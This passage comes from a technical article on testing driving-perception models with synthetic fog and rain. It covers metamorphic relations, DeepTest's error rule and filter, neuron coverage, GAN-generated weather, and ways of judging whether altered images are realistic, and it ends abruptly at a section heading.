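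They next trained the detectors further on real foggy photographs. At the default learning rate, every detector that had started with artificial fog ended up worse than one trained without it, a problem known as negative transfer. A learning rate ten times as high reversed the result:

| Earlier training | mAP on real fog, default rate | mAP on real fog, tenfold rate |
|---|---|---|
| No artificial fog | 0.2553 | not given |
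| Clear2Fog, fixed | 0.2450 | 0.2567 |
| Clear2Fog, mixed | 0.2487 | 0.2610 |
| Multifog KITTI | 0.2357 | 0.2670 |

The first version of the paper reported a gain of 1.67 points (0.0167) over training on real fog alone. The revised version averages three training runs, and its largest gain is 1.17 points, from Multifog KITTI. The best gain from Clear2Fog is 0.57 points. Multifog KITTI was therefore more useful for training, even though people had judged its fog less realistic in nearly every comparison. The two sets also differ in their underlying photographs, so the fog may not explain the whole difference.

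Even these small gains are uncertain. Mohamed and Huang used the same test set of only about 170 photographs to compare learning rates and to report the gains. They also compared the results at the higher rate with a real-only detector trained at the default rate. That detector might have improved at the higher rate as well.

### The separate effects of rain

Rain changes a photograph in several ways at once, and each requires different information:

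| Effect | What a program needs to know | Can it be drawn on one photograph? |
|---|---|---|
| Streaks from nearby drops | Exposure time, speed of the car and the drops | Yes, approximately |
| Pale veil from distant drops | Distance to each surface | Yes, with a depth map |
| Wet, reflective road | Which pixels show the road, and where objects and lights stand | Partly |
| Drops on the glass | Size and position of the drops, focus of the camera | Yes, approximately |
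| Wipers | Position and timing of the blades | Yes, but a video needs consistent timing |
| Spray from other vehicles | Their position and speed, and the water on the road | Only roughly |

Nearby raindrops produce the streaks, and distant ones produce the veil. A drop 2 mm across falls at about 6.5 metres per second, or 6.5 cm during a 10-millisecond exposure. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, it leaves a streak 1 pixel wide and about 33 pixels long at a distance of 2 m. At 20 m, the streak is about 3 pixels long and a tenth of a pixel wide, which is too faint to make out. Together, many such drops reduce contrast with distance much as fog does, so the fog formula can approximate the veil.

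On a motorway, the car's motion affects the streaks more than the drops' fall does. At 30 metres per second and with the same exposure, a drop 2 m ahead that appears 500 pixels from the point the car is heading towards leaves a streak of about 75 pixels, directed away from that point. Near-vertical streaks are realistic for a parked or slow car.

A wet road is harder to draw because it acts partly as a mirror. On flat ground, an object's reflection starts where the object touches the road and extends downwards in the picture, so a program has to find that point for every car, post and building. It also has to invent any reflected detail that the photograph does not show, such as the underside of a lorry or a street lamp above the frame.

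Simulating drops on the windscreen does not require a depth map, because the drops do not depend on the distance of the scene behind them. But they are badly out of focus. When the camera from the earlier example, with its 3 mm lens opening, is focused on the far distance, each point of a drop 5 cm from the lens spreads over 60 pixels. A realistic drop is therefore a large, soft patch that bends and blurs the view, rather than a few small, sharp circles.

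A wiper is easy to draw as a dark band across one frame, but in a video the drops must build up, vanish as the blade passes and build up again. Spray also changes from moment to moment, and it is concentrated behind the wheels of other vehicles. The fog formula could describe spray only if β varied through the space around each vehicle, and a photograph taken on a dry road does not show how much water the tyres would throw up.

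### CascadeRS

CascadeRS, a program released in November 2026, adds wet surfaces to the usual streaks and haze. Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026), in *Rain Beyond Streaks*, built it around two existing networks, one that estimates depth and one that finds the road and pavement. The rain itself comes from fixed rules, which the program applies in four steps:

1. **Reflections:** it mirrors the upper part of the picture onto the ground, blurs the result and makes bright areas stronger.
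2. **Puddles:** it uses Perlin noise to draw irregular shapes on the ground and adds rippled reflections inside them.
3. **Fog:** it applies a version of the fog formula, with extra mist near the road.
4. **Streaks:** it adds ten layers of streaks, from long and bright to short and faint.

A single intensity setting from 0 to 100 controls all four. It has no physical unit such as millimetres of rain per hour.

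Some of the rules get the geometry only roughly right. CascadeRS mirrors the image about the highest row that contains ground, which is close to the horizon on a flat road. The reflection of an object at distance Z therefore appears too high by about 2 × f × h/Z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels and h is the height of the camera. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.5 m above the road, the error is 30 pixels for a building 100 m away and 300 pixels for a lorry 10 m away. An ordinary car lies almost entirely below the horizon, so it gets no reflection.

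The streak layers have a similar problem. CascadeRS draws the long, bright streaks only over nearby surfaces and the faint ones only over distant surfaces. Real drops close to the camera also fall in front of distant buildings, so bright streaks should cross the buildings too.

To test how realistic the images look, Tijink and colleagues asked 77 participants to rate single images from 1 (not realistic) to 5 (very realistic). The comparison included real rain photographs and images from three earlier methods. Two of these methods, PBR and Cityscapes-Rain, use physical rules but leave out wet surfaces. The third, TPSeNCE, is a trained image generator.

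| Images | Rated 4 or 5 | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real rain | 70.5% | 38.8% |
| CascadeRS | 60.9% | 19.3% |
| TPSeNCE | 60.3% | 20.9% |
| Cityscapes-Rain | 50.0% | 14.6% |
| PBR | 33.6% | 12.0% |

People rated CascadeRS and TPSeNCE almost equally, and gave real rain the top rating about twice as often as either. TPSeNCE had some advantage because Tijink and colleagues discarded its images with obvious faults, such as puddles off the ground. When participants ranked four versions of the same scene, CascadeRS came first with 2,015 points and TPSeNCE second with 1,718. In a separate ranking of partial versions, people preferred streaks with reflections to streaks alone, and preferred the version that added puddles to both. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that also judged the images, ranked Cityscapes-Rain slightly ahead of CascadeRS.

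Tijink and colleagues compared the images with real rain photographs using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when a network extracts similar features from two sets of images. The results were mixed. CascadeRS images had an average distance of 98 from RID, a set of real rain photographs, compared with 132 for the unaltered dry photographs. Against the rain photographs in ACDC, however, the average was 123 for CascadeRS and 118 for the dry photographs, so by this measure adding artificial rain made the pictures slightly less like the real rain in that dataset.

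Rain intensity had a large effect that the average does not show. The distance to ACDC rose from 99 for the lightest rain to 165 for the heaviest, and only settings of 50 or below gave a smaller distance than the dry photographs. Tijink and colleagues point out that both real sets contain little extreme rain. ACDC also has many pictures with drops on the glass, which CascadeRS does not simulate.

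They also compared how much real and artificial rain lower the scores of existing models. Adding reflections to the rain streaks reduced segmentation accuracy more than the later step of adding puddles, so a test with streaks alone misses an important difficulty. For SegFormer, one of three segmentation models, scores on CascadeRS images overlapped substantially with those on real rain. The other two did much worse in heavy artificial rain than in real rain. The right intensity of artificial rain therefore depends on the model, which makes it hard to set in advance.

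A detector can also have similar average scores on synthetic and real rain but make different errors. One object detector's average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 32.2 on clear Cityscapes photographs and 19.1 on real rain in ACDC. On CascadeRS images it fell steadily from 30.8 at the lightest setting to 19.9 at the heaviest. But at the heaviest setting, the detector scored lower than in real rain on small objects (1.1 against 3.8) and higher on large ones (46.8 against 41.7). Cityscapes and ACDC also show different streets, so rain is not the only reason for the lower score on ACDC.

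Training on CascadeRS images helped models most in recognising the surfaces that the program changes. Tijink and colleagues added artificial rain to 30% of the Cityscapes training images and tested two segmentation models on real rain. The IoU for road rose by 0.10 for SegFormer and 0.19 for GCNet, and the IoU for pavement rose by 0.13 and 0.23. SegFormer became worse at recognising buses and bicycles, and its mIoU hardly changed. Object detection on real rain did not improve consistently, but the detection task covered only road users such as cars and pedestrians, not the road itself.

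## When the correct driving response stays the same

A tester who alters a photograph needs to know how the model should respond to the new image. A program can produce thousands of these images in an hour, but no driver steered through the altered scenes, so there is no recorded correct response. Software engineers call this the oracle problem.

### Metamorphic relations

Testers can get around the problem by comparing two outputs. *Metamorphic relations* are rules about how a program's output should change, or stay the same, when its input changes in a known way. *DeepRoad* (2018), which describes a tool for testing driving models in artificial weather, explains the idea with the sine function. A tester may not know the sine of 1.3, but sin(−x) must equal −sin(x), and sin(x + 2π) must equal sin(x). A program that breaks either equation has a bug, even if the tester can't say which of the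 two outputs is wrong.

Each relation consists of an input relation and an output relation. In an example from *MarMot* (2023), which applies such relations to cars while they drive, the second image is a slightly brighter copy of the first (the input relation), and the two outputs should be almost equal (the output relation). A program can satisfy a relation and still be wrong. For example, a program that always returns 0 satisfies both sine equations, and a driving model that always holds the wheel straight passes every test that requires the steering angle to stay the same.

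The output relation can also require a change. If a program mirrors a road photograph from left to right, the correct steering angle changes sign, much as the sine does. (The mirrored traffic then drives on the other side of the road, so even this relation works best on an empty one.)

### DeepTest's rule

The strictest relation for steering would require exactly the same angle on the seed image and the altered image. That would raise constant false alarms, because a car can take the same bend safely at slightly different angles. A very loose relation would miss real errors. Tian and colleagues set the tolerance by the model's own average error on unaltered images. An altered image passes if

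(aᵢ − tᵢ)² ≤ λ × MSE_orig

where aᵢ is the human driver's angle for the seed image, tᵢ is the model's angle for the altered image, and MSE_orig is the model's MSE on the seed images. The tester chooses λ. Taking square roots and multiplying by 25 converts the rule into degrees:

| Model | MSE_orig | Allowed error, λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rambo | 0.05 | 5.6° | 12.5° | 17.7° |
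| Chauffeur | 0.06 | 6.1° | 13.7° | 19.4° |
| Epoch | 0.10 | 7.9° | 17.7° | 25.0° |

The least accurate model gets the most lenient test. With λ = 10, Epoch could turn the wheels fully on a straight road and still pass. Error counts for different models are therefore not directly comparable.

The rule also departs from a true metamorphic relation, because it compares the model's output on the altered image with the human's angle rather than with the model's own output on the seed image. It therefore needs labelled seed images, and a model that already steers badly on a seed image can fail on the altered one even if the alteration made no difference. This seems to have happened rarely. The altered images that broke the rule had an MSE of 0.41, which is unsurprising because the rule selects images with large errors, but their seed images had an MSE of only 0.035, so the models had mostly steered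 well before the alteration.

For some alterations the human's angle is no longer the right answer. To exclude these, Tian and colleagues added a filter. For each transformation at each setting, they calculated the MSE over all the altered images and counted errors only if

|MSE_altered − MSE_orig| ≤ ε

They did not apply the filter to fog or rain, which they believed should leave the steering angle unchanged. They also did not apply it to combined transformations, because it cannot isolate the effect of each one.

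### What the experiment found

The experiment covered the three Udacity models, DeepTest's nine transformations (all but fog and rain count as simple), and combinations found by a guided search. The number of errors depended heavily on the two thresholds:

| λ | Simple, ε = 0.01 | Simple, ε = 0.03 | Simple, ε = 0.05 | Fog | Rain | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,666 | 23,391 | 29,649 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
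| 3 | 1,396 | 2,414 | 3,376 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 |
| 5 | 95 | 330 | 641 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 23 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

The total of 6,339 errors comes from the row for λ = 5, with ε = 0.03 for the simple transformations. (The paper's text swaps the figures for fog and rain, but its tables agree with each other.)

As λ rises from 1 to 10, the error count falls by 99% for rain, from 6,133 to 63, but by only 69% for fog. Most of the rain errors were therefore moderate, while many of the fog errors were very large. Tian and colleagues chose λ as a compromise between false alarms and missed errors and did not base it on how far a car can stray before it leaves its lane, so neither 6,133 nor 63 is the true number of dangerous errors in rain.

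The total also reflects one model more than driving models in general, since Rambo's 4,112 errors in fog make up 65% of it. Chauffeur made 201 errors in fog and Epoch made 135. In rain, Chauffeur made the most errors, with 650, followed by Epoch with 64 and Rambo with 27.

Tian and colleagues estimated the number of false alarms by checking the reported errors by eye, and judged 130 of them (2%) to be safe steering. The share was under 1% for fog, 3% for rain, 6% for the guided search and 8% for simple transformations. One false alarm they show is Epoch's output for a frame shifted by 50 pixels in both directions. They describe the check as subjective. It also covered only reported errors, so it doesn't estimate how many errors the rule missed.

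Retraining Epoch on some of the images with artificial weather cut its MSE from 0.18 to 0.10 on fog and from 0.10 to 0.09 on unaltered images. These gains probably overstate the benefit, partly because the artificial weather was the same in training and testing. The foggy and rainy images also all came from one recording, which Tian and colleagues split at random into training and test sets. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so most test images had a close match in the training set, with the same road and steering angle.

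### Neuron coverage

DeepTest's guided search adds transformations two at a time to activate new neurons, not to find steering errors directly. It uses neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test image. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage as a counterpart to code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. Code coverage is of little use for neural networks because almost any image runs all the code.

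From 100 seed images, the search raised coverage of Chauffeur's convolutional network from 46% to 88%. It is much less certain that higher coverage makes a better test. In Tian and colleagues' own data, the correlation between coverage and steering angle was 0.78 for Epoch but about −0.1 for Chauffeur and Rambo. According to *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), 25 random inputs can bring coverage close to 100%, in which case the measure can't distinguish a small test set from a thorough one. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that coverage is only weakly related to robustness.

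The most detailed criticism comes from Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks, including two steering models that use Udacity data, and deliberately increased coverage by varying amounts. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of errors found, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural. The images contained small, targeted pixel changes rather than fog or rotation, so the result may not carry over fully to DeepTest. They warn against making coverage the goal of a search, though they don't call it useless.

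Some of the guided images may also combine a large shift with a shear or a rotation, and no filter removed those for which the human's steering angle was no longer correct. The search produced 254 images for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo. If the 820 errors came from these images, the rule flagged 35%, 29% and 77% of them, respectively.

### Which alterations preserve the label

Whether an alteration is label-preserving depends on the label as well as on the alteration:

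| Alteration | Correct steering angle | Correct speed | Correct scene labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate change in brightness | Same | Same | Same |
| Light fog | Same | Same or slightly lower | Same |
| Dense fog | Same, where the road is still visible | Lower | Unclear for hidden objects |
| Shift or shear that puts the car off-centre | Back towards the lane centre | About the same | Move with the image |
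| Rotation by 30 degrees | Unclear | Unclear | Rotate with the image |

Brightening an image or adding light fog doesn't change the correct steering angle, as long as clipping or haze doesn't erase the lane lines. Rotation is harder to judge because a tilted image has more than one possible cause. If the camera has come loose, the road is unchanged and the human driver's recorded steering angle is still right. If the car is leaning by 30 degrees, it is probably about to roll over, and no steering angle recorded on a level road applies. A sensible system might treat the image as a fault and stop in either case.

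When a shift or shear shows the road as seen from an off-centre car, the car should steer back. Bojarski and colleagues changed the labels of their shifted training images for this reason. The correction is small, though. In the earlier example, the car moves back 1 m in two seconds at 15 metres per second. If its axles are 2.8 m apart, its front wheels would turn by only about 0.7 degrees. At 5 metres per second, they would turn by about 6 degrees.

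DeepTest's tolerance at λ = 5 is at least 12.5 degrees, which is loose enough to pass both a model that correctly steers back and one that ignores the shift and drifts out of its lane. The wrong label therefore causes few false alarms here. A more useful relation would require the angle to change in a particular direction. For example, if the altered image shows the car 1 m too far to the right, the model should steer further left than it did on the seed image.

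### Relations for speed

In dense fog, the correct response is to slow down. A driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 94 m to stop from 30 m/s. That is short enough if visibility is 150 m, but if it is 50 m, the car can be going no faster than about 20 m/s. A model that steers perfectly through the thicker fog at 30 m/s is dangerous, but it would pass a test that checks only the steering angle. DeepTest could not check speed because its three models didn't control it.

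To test speed, a relation has to state an inequality. In *RMT*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) criticised earlier work for using only relations in which outputs stay equal. They proposed rules such as requiring a car to reduce its speed by a certain ratio when another vehicle is a given distance ahead. Both kinds of relation are still in use. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) changes the weather to snow and requires the output to stay within an error threshold. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes a rule that a car should slow down when day changes to night, and others that require steering to stay the same.

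Traffic law is one source of such rules. *AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used language models to turn 110 German and Californian traffic rules into relations of the form "given this kind of road, when this is added, the car should do that". Image generators then added elements such as a red light, a pedestrian or a dust storm to real driving scenes. Six models that predict both speed and steering broke the relations in 9% to 28% of the tests, depending on the model and the region.

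Even a relation based on traffic law can be wrong in a particular scene. One of the generated relations required a car to slow down when a 50 km/h sign appears, which is wrong if the car is already driving at 40 km/h. Another required a car to keep its speed when a green light appears, so a stationary car would never start moving. Liang and colleagues therefore matched each relation to scenes in which the car's speed made it applicable.

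They also asked 15 licensed drivers to judge the models' responses in 118 pairs of clips. The drivers' verdicts matched the relation's in 66.2% of cases:

| | Drivers saw a safety problem | Drivers saw no problem |
|---|---|---|
| Model broke the relation | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| Model satisfied the relation | 19.0% | 36.9% |

Random guesses with the same overall frequencies would agree about 50% of the time, so 66.2% is only a modest improvement. In one disputed case, a model kept its speed after snow appeared. This violated the relation, but the drivers thought the road looked safe enough. In another, a model slowed for a red light, which satisfied the relation, but the drivers expected it to stop. The drivers also agreed only weakly with each other, which suggests that some of these scenes have no single correct speed. "Slow down in snow" is a reasonable rule, but a tester also has to decide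 how much the model should slow down and from what speed.

### Is DeepTest's filter circular?

The filter excludes a transformation if the model's average error rises too far. It is meant to remove transformations after which the human driver's steering angle no longer fits the image. But the error can also rise because the model handles a transformation badly, so the filter can exclude the very failures the test is supposed to find.

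Suppose a model has an MSE of 0.05 on the seed images and ε is 0.03, so the average on altered images may rise to 0.08. Suppose each serious failure has a squared error of 0.41, the average that Tian and colleagues measured, and the other images stay at 0.05. If a transformation makes the model fail on 5% of images, the average is 0.068 and the filter keeps those failures. If it makes the model fail on 20%, the average is 0.122 and the filter removes all of them. Above a failure rate of about 8%, a worse model gets a better result because its failures are no longer counted.

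The fog results show how the filter can hide errors. Epoch's MSE was 0.18 on fog and 0.10 on unaltered images, a difference of 0.08, so fog would have failed the filter at every value of ε in the table. Epoch's 135 fog errors would not have been counted, and Rambo's 4,112 would almost certainly have been excluded too. These errors, the experiment's largest finding, were counted only because its designers decided in advance that fog preserves the steering angle.

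A low error count for a simple transformation is therefore hard to interpret. The results list no errors for Rambo on rotated or shifted images. Rambo may have steered well on them, or it may have steered so badly that the filter removed every setting. Raising the filter's limit, ε, from 0.03 to 0.05 nearly doubles the number of errors from simple transformations, from 330 to 641.

The filter is still defensible for a tool meant only to find some errors. It discards real errors along with false alarms, but a developer who wants examples to fix may accept that. It is a poor basis for comparing models or deciding which transformations are most dangerous. For those purposes, the tester has to decide, without looking at the model's performance, whether the label still applies.

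Checking that the correct response has stayed the same matters most in searches for failures. If an alteration changes the correct answer, a model that responds correctly will appear to have failed, so the search will collect such images. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured this effect by showing 220 people images from five programs that generate images to fool classifiers. For photographs of house numbers, people still recognised most of the images as digits, but on average only 38% of these showed the original digit. In the others, the supposed error was not evidence of a fault, and the classifier may have been right. Some of these programs redraw digits freely, so adding fog or changing brightness should preserve the correct answer much more often, but combined geometric changes could have a similar problem.

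### Human ability as the limit

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes using human performance to set the range of image alterations in a test. If an alteration doesn't affect a human's decision, it should not affect the model's either. Alterations within that range stay in the test even if the model handles them badly.

They first needed a common scale for different transformations. The same increase in brightness can reveal a car in a dark picture and hide one in a bright picture, so the transformation's setting is a poor guide to how much a person can still see. They used a measure called visual change instead. It is 0 if the alteration is invisible or improves the picture, and otherwise

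Δv = 1 − VIF

where VIF, or visual information fidelity, is an existing measure of how much of the original picture's visual information survives. Δv approaches 1 as the picture becomes unrecognisable.

About 2,000 people looked at photographs for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they contained a car. For each of eight transformations, Hu and colleagues found the level of visual change at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on unaltered photographs. That level was 0.98 for defocus blur, 0.84 for frost and 0.48 for random colour changes.

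Within that range, they set two requirements. Correctness-preservation requires the model to be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals. Prediction-preservation requires the model to keep giving the same answers, right or wrong, about as consistently as it does when the alteration is barely visible. Prediction-preservation can be tested without labels, which makes it closer to a metamorphic relation than DeepTest's rule is.

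None of 13 image classifiers satisfied the requirements with 95% confidence, but some of the gaps were tiny. With added noise, the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 99.5% to 99.1%. Another network, tested on much smaller photographs, lost eight percentage points when the contrast changed. The size of the gap is therefore more informative than the verdict, because the models that failed range from nearly perfect to clearly unreliable.

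The limit depends partly on the experiment. It marks the point at which a statistical test detects a drop in human accuracy, and an experiment with more participants can detect a smaller drop, which could lower the limit. The limit also varies with the photographs. For frost, it was 0.84 on the larger photographs and 0.61 on the small ones. A team would need new human data for its own camera and task.

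The choice of task matters more for driving, because recognising a car in a fifth of a second differs from judging its distance or choosing a steering angle. A person may notice a grey shape in fog without knowing whether it is 30 or 80 m away. Drivers also watch a continuous scene, so a test that briefly shows them a still picture may underestimate what they can see. A more relevant experiment would show drivers altered road scenes and ask them to steer or brake.

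The visual change measure also doesn't apply to the transformations whose labels are most doubtful. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) note that it works only for changes to pixel values, not for geometric ones. It can set a limit for blur or noise but not for rotation, shear or shift. A shifted photograph can also remain perfectly clear to a human and still require a different steering angle.

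Networks sometimes outperform people on heavily altered images. Shen and colleagues extended the experiment to 7,718 people, 14 transformations and 16 kinds of object. No network matched human accuracy over the whole range of visual change, and the gap was largest for blur. But in very heavy noise, with Δv above 0.85, three networks were more accurate than people. Stopping the test where people begin to fail would leave out conditions in which a machine might still recognize objects well enough to help.

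Noise also affects people and networks differently. Human accuracy fell in much the same way for four kinds of noise, so one human experiment could set the limit for all four. Most of the networks performed better on uniform noise than on Gaussian noise, so a tester would still have to test the model on each kind.

Finally, a car will encounter fog too thick for any human to see the road. Hu and colleagues' requirements do not cover images of such fog, but the car should still slow down, warn the driver or stop. To test whether it does, an engineer would need those images and a relation that requires the model to act differently as visibility falls.

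## What it means for a test image to be realistic

When a model steers well on a clear photograph but badly on a foggy copy, the cause may be that the copy is unrealistic. *DeepRoad* raised this objection to DeepTest in 2018. According to the paper, car cameras rarely record anything like an affine-warped scene, and DeepTest's fog looks like a dimmed photograph mixed with scrambled smoke. DeepTest's rain is a group of lines over a dry scene, whereas a camera in real rain tends to get wet and take blurred pictures. If few test images look authentic, an engineer cannot tell whether an error comes from the model or from the test.

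Tian and colleagues had already conceded that their synthetic fog and rain were not fully realistic, and expected better image processing to improve them. It can for fog, since a depth map removes the largest error. It can't for shearing, which makes lamp posts lean however well a program does it. The objection to affine images is slightly too broad, though, because rotation does reproduce the view from a tilted camera.

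### DeepRoad's generated weather

DeepRoad replaces hand-made filters with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces images and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated, so the generator's images have to become more convincing as training continues. DeepRoad uses a type of GAN called UNIT, which can learn from clear and rainy photographs of different places instead of matching pairs.

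UNIT is based on the assumption that a clear photograph and a rainy one of the same scene can share one code, a list of numbers that describes the scene's contents. Each kind of weather has its own encoder, which turns photographs into codes, and its own generator, which turns codes back into pictures. To add rain, the program encodes a clear photograph and passes the code to the rain generator.

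Training penalises the networks if they alter a picture when encoding and decoding it within the same weather, or if the discriminator classifies a generated picture as fake. It also penalises them if a picture converted from clear to rainy and back differs from the original. This last penalty discourages changes to the scene but cannot rule them out, because a generator could move a kerb when adding rain and the kerb could be moved back when the rain is removed.

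DeepRoad's clear images came from two Udacity motorway recordings. Its bad-weather images came from YouTube, with 1,000 frames from a video of heavy snow and 1,000 from an hour-long video of hard rain. The developers manually removed frames that showed wipers. The generator therefore learned what rain looks like from wiper-free frames of a single video.

*DeepRoad* supports its claim of realism with visual comparisons. It prints generated images near real YouTube frames, notes that the rainy images in both sets lack sharpness, and describes the generated images as hard to distinguish from real ones. It reports no ratings by independent viewers and no measurement of how much the generated images differ from real ones.

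The test results show why that matters. DeepRoad counts an error when the steering angle on the generated image differs from the angle on the original by more than a set tolerance. In snow, with a tolerance of 10 degrees, it found 11,635 errors by the model Autumn, 4,839 by Chauffeur and 334 by Rwightman. In rain, Autumn made 5,279 errors, and the count was the same at tolerances of 20, 30 and 40 degrees. So the angle changed by more than 40 degrees in all of those frames, which looks more like a breakdown than a response to rain.

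*DeepRoad* suggests that Autumn performs poorly because it keeps no memory of earlier frames. The generator could also be the cause, because Autumn steers by the apparent motion between frames and DeepRoad converts each frame separately, so any flicker could look like motion. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, which is the same problem *DeepRoad* found in DeepTest.

### Five meanings of "realistic"

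Part of the disagreement comes from the word itself. A test image can be realistic in at least five senses, and an image can pass in one sense and fail in another:

| Meaning | How testers measure it | An image that passes here but fails elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| It looks real to people | Ratings, or choices between images | An even haze that viewers accept, though it fades near and far objects equally |
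| It obeys the physics | A formula, or instruments | Correctly calculated fog over a sunny street, where sharp shadows give it away |
| It is statistically close to real images | Distance between features that a network extracts | A blue-tinted street that resembles real rain photographs by this measure but is dry |
| It keeps the scene's contents | Comparing labels before and after, or asking people | A dimmed daytime photograph that keeps every car but does not look like night |
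| It provokes the same errors as the real condition | Running the driving model on both | A crude grey patch that hides a pedestrian as completely as real fog would |

Which sense of realism matters depends on the test's purpose. Testers who reuse labels need the transformation to keep the image's contents the same. To predict failures on the road, they need the model to make the same errors on synthetic images as on real ones, and the other senses of realism are useful mainly as clues to whether it will. Appearance can be a poor clue. For example, viewers preferred Clear2Fog's images to an older set that was more useful for training.

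### Judging by eye and by statistics

*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these measures directly. Six programs each made fog, rain, snow and night versions of 40 clear-day photographs from ACDC. Two of the programs, imgaug and albumentations, follow fixed rules, such as adding noise or changing the brightness. The other four are generative editors from 2025 that follow a written instruction.

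Three vision-language models then judged each altered image beside its original. They accepted it only if the weather looked convincing and the scene was otherwise unchanged.

The statistical measure starts with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, which turns each image into 768 numbers. Real rain photographs have an average for these numbers, μ, and a pattern of variation around it, Σ. The Mahalanobis distance of an image x from real rain is

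d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

If each image were described by a single number, this distance would be the gap between that number and the average, divided by the standard deviation. If real rain averaged 10 with a standard deviation of 2, an image at 16 would have a distance of 3. Ruck and colleagues then subtract a second distance, from the image to the average of all the bad-weather photographs. This cancels features that road scenes have in common, and a negative result means the image is closer to real rain than to bad weather in general.

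| Program | Accepted by the judges | Average distance from real images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 94.8% | 53.7 |
| Gemini (Google) | 90.2% | 57.8 |
| GPT-Image-1 (OpenAI) | 85.8% | 46.5 |
| Flux (Black Forest Labs) | 62.6% | 99.9 |
| imgaug | 26.3% | 201.5 |
| albumentations | 24.2% | 299.6 |

Both measures put the generative editors well ahead of the rule-based programs, but they differ on individual images. Two "rain" images from the rule-based programs had a blue tint but no drops or wet road, and all three judges rejected them. Their distances from real rain were −2.4 and 1.6. Real rain photographs that Ruck and colleagues had set aside averaged 0.2, so one of these dry scenes was closer to "rain" than a typical photograph of rain. The tint probably resembles the light of an overcast day.

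Distance has the same weakness for night images. Some of Flux's were almost completely black but had distances of 92 to 142. Images from Gemini and Qwen with lit street lamps and visible roads had distances of 337 to 406, although all three judges accepted them. A tester who chose night images by distance alone would keep the black ones.

Ruck and colleagues conclude that the judges are the better guide to how real an image looks, but they based this on their own inspection of extreme cases and did not compare the judges' verdicts with those of independent human viewers. Among the judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 43.8% of the altered images, GPT-4o accepted 72.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 75.9%. But all three ranked the four generative editors in much the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

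The judges did not accept every real photograph either. They accepted all of the night scenes and 99.2% of those in fog, but only 93.3% in rain and 91.7% in snow, perhaps because light rain or snow can be hard to see. Qwen's artificial rain also scored 93.3%, but this does not show that it is as realistic as real rain. When judging altered images, the judges knew that a program had added the weather and also checked the scene against the original, whereas for real photographs they saw one picture and judged only the weather.

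Fog was the easiest condition to imitate. The two rule-based programs had 61.7% and 64.2% of their fog images accepted, but less than 20% for each other condition. Fog mainly lowers contrast, which simple image processing can do. These rates are based on how plausible the fog looks, and making it physically correct is much harder. In one rejected image, a judge noticed that the fog faded the foreground about as much as the distant buildings, an error that a depth map corrects.

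### Checking rain against instruments

Artificial rain can be unrealistic even when it is made with real water. Some test sites spray cars from overhead nozzles and describe the spray by a nominal intensity in millimetres per hour. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from CARISSMA, a German site, where settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h produced average intensities of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h.

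At another site, they measured the spray at 45 points in an area 2.4 m wide and 7.2 m long. The nominal setting was drizzle throughout. Average intensity along straight paths through this area ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 mm/h, so the result of a test would depend on where in the lane the car drove.

The drops also differed from those in natural rain, where larger drops fall faster. The nozzles produced many small, slow drops, and in parts of the spray size and speed were hardly related. Xia and colleagues sorted the drops at each point into a grid by size and speed, then compared each grid with the average grid for real rain of similar intensity, taken from more than 10,000 one-minute samples. The more closely the two grids match, the higher the realism score.

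They then calculated which real rainfall each path best represents. If Rᵢ is the measured intensity at point i and wᵢ is the realism score there, the equivalent rainfall is

R = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose half of a path gets 10 mm/h of rain with a realism score of 0.6, and the other half gets 16 mm/h with a score of 0.2. The plain average is 13 mm/h, but the equivalent rainfall is 11.5 mm/h because the less realistic half has less weight.

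Finally, they checked whether a sensor responds to the spray as it does to rain. They placed a dummy 20 m from a lidar and counted the laser points that came back from it, then compared the count and the strength of the reflections with recordings in real rain of similar intensity. Three of the six paths show how the measures can disagree:

| Path | Equivalent rainfall | Drop realism | Lidar response |
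|---|---|---|---|
| II | 13.19 ± 1.75 mm/h | 0.23 | At or below the low end of the real range |
| IV | 11.54 ± 0.31 mm/h | 0.43 | Closer to the real range |
| V | 5.48 ± 0.87 mm/h | 0.69 | Far too many points |

Of the six paths, path V had the most realistic drop measurements, but its drops did not affect the lidar as real rain does. Xia and colleagues instead recommend path IV and another path with similar results. They had already used the lidar readings to widen the uncertainty ranges, so those readings cannot independently confirm that choice.

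The experiment did not test cameras, which might rank the paths differently, but it sets a standard that altered photographs rarely meet. Even if a rain program labelled its intensity setting in millimetres per hour, someone would still have to check the drops and the model's response against real rain.

### Checking that the road survives

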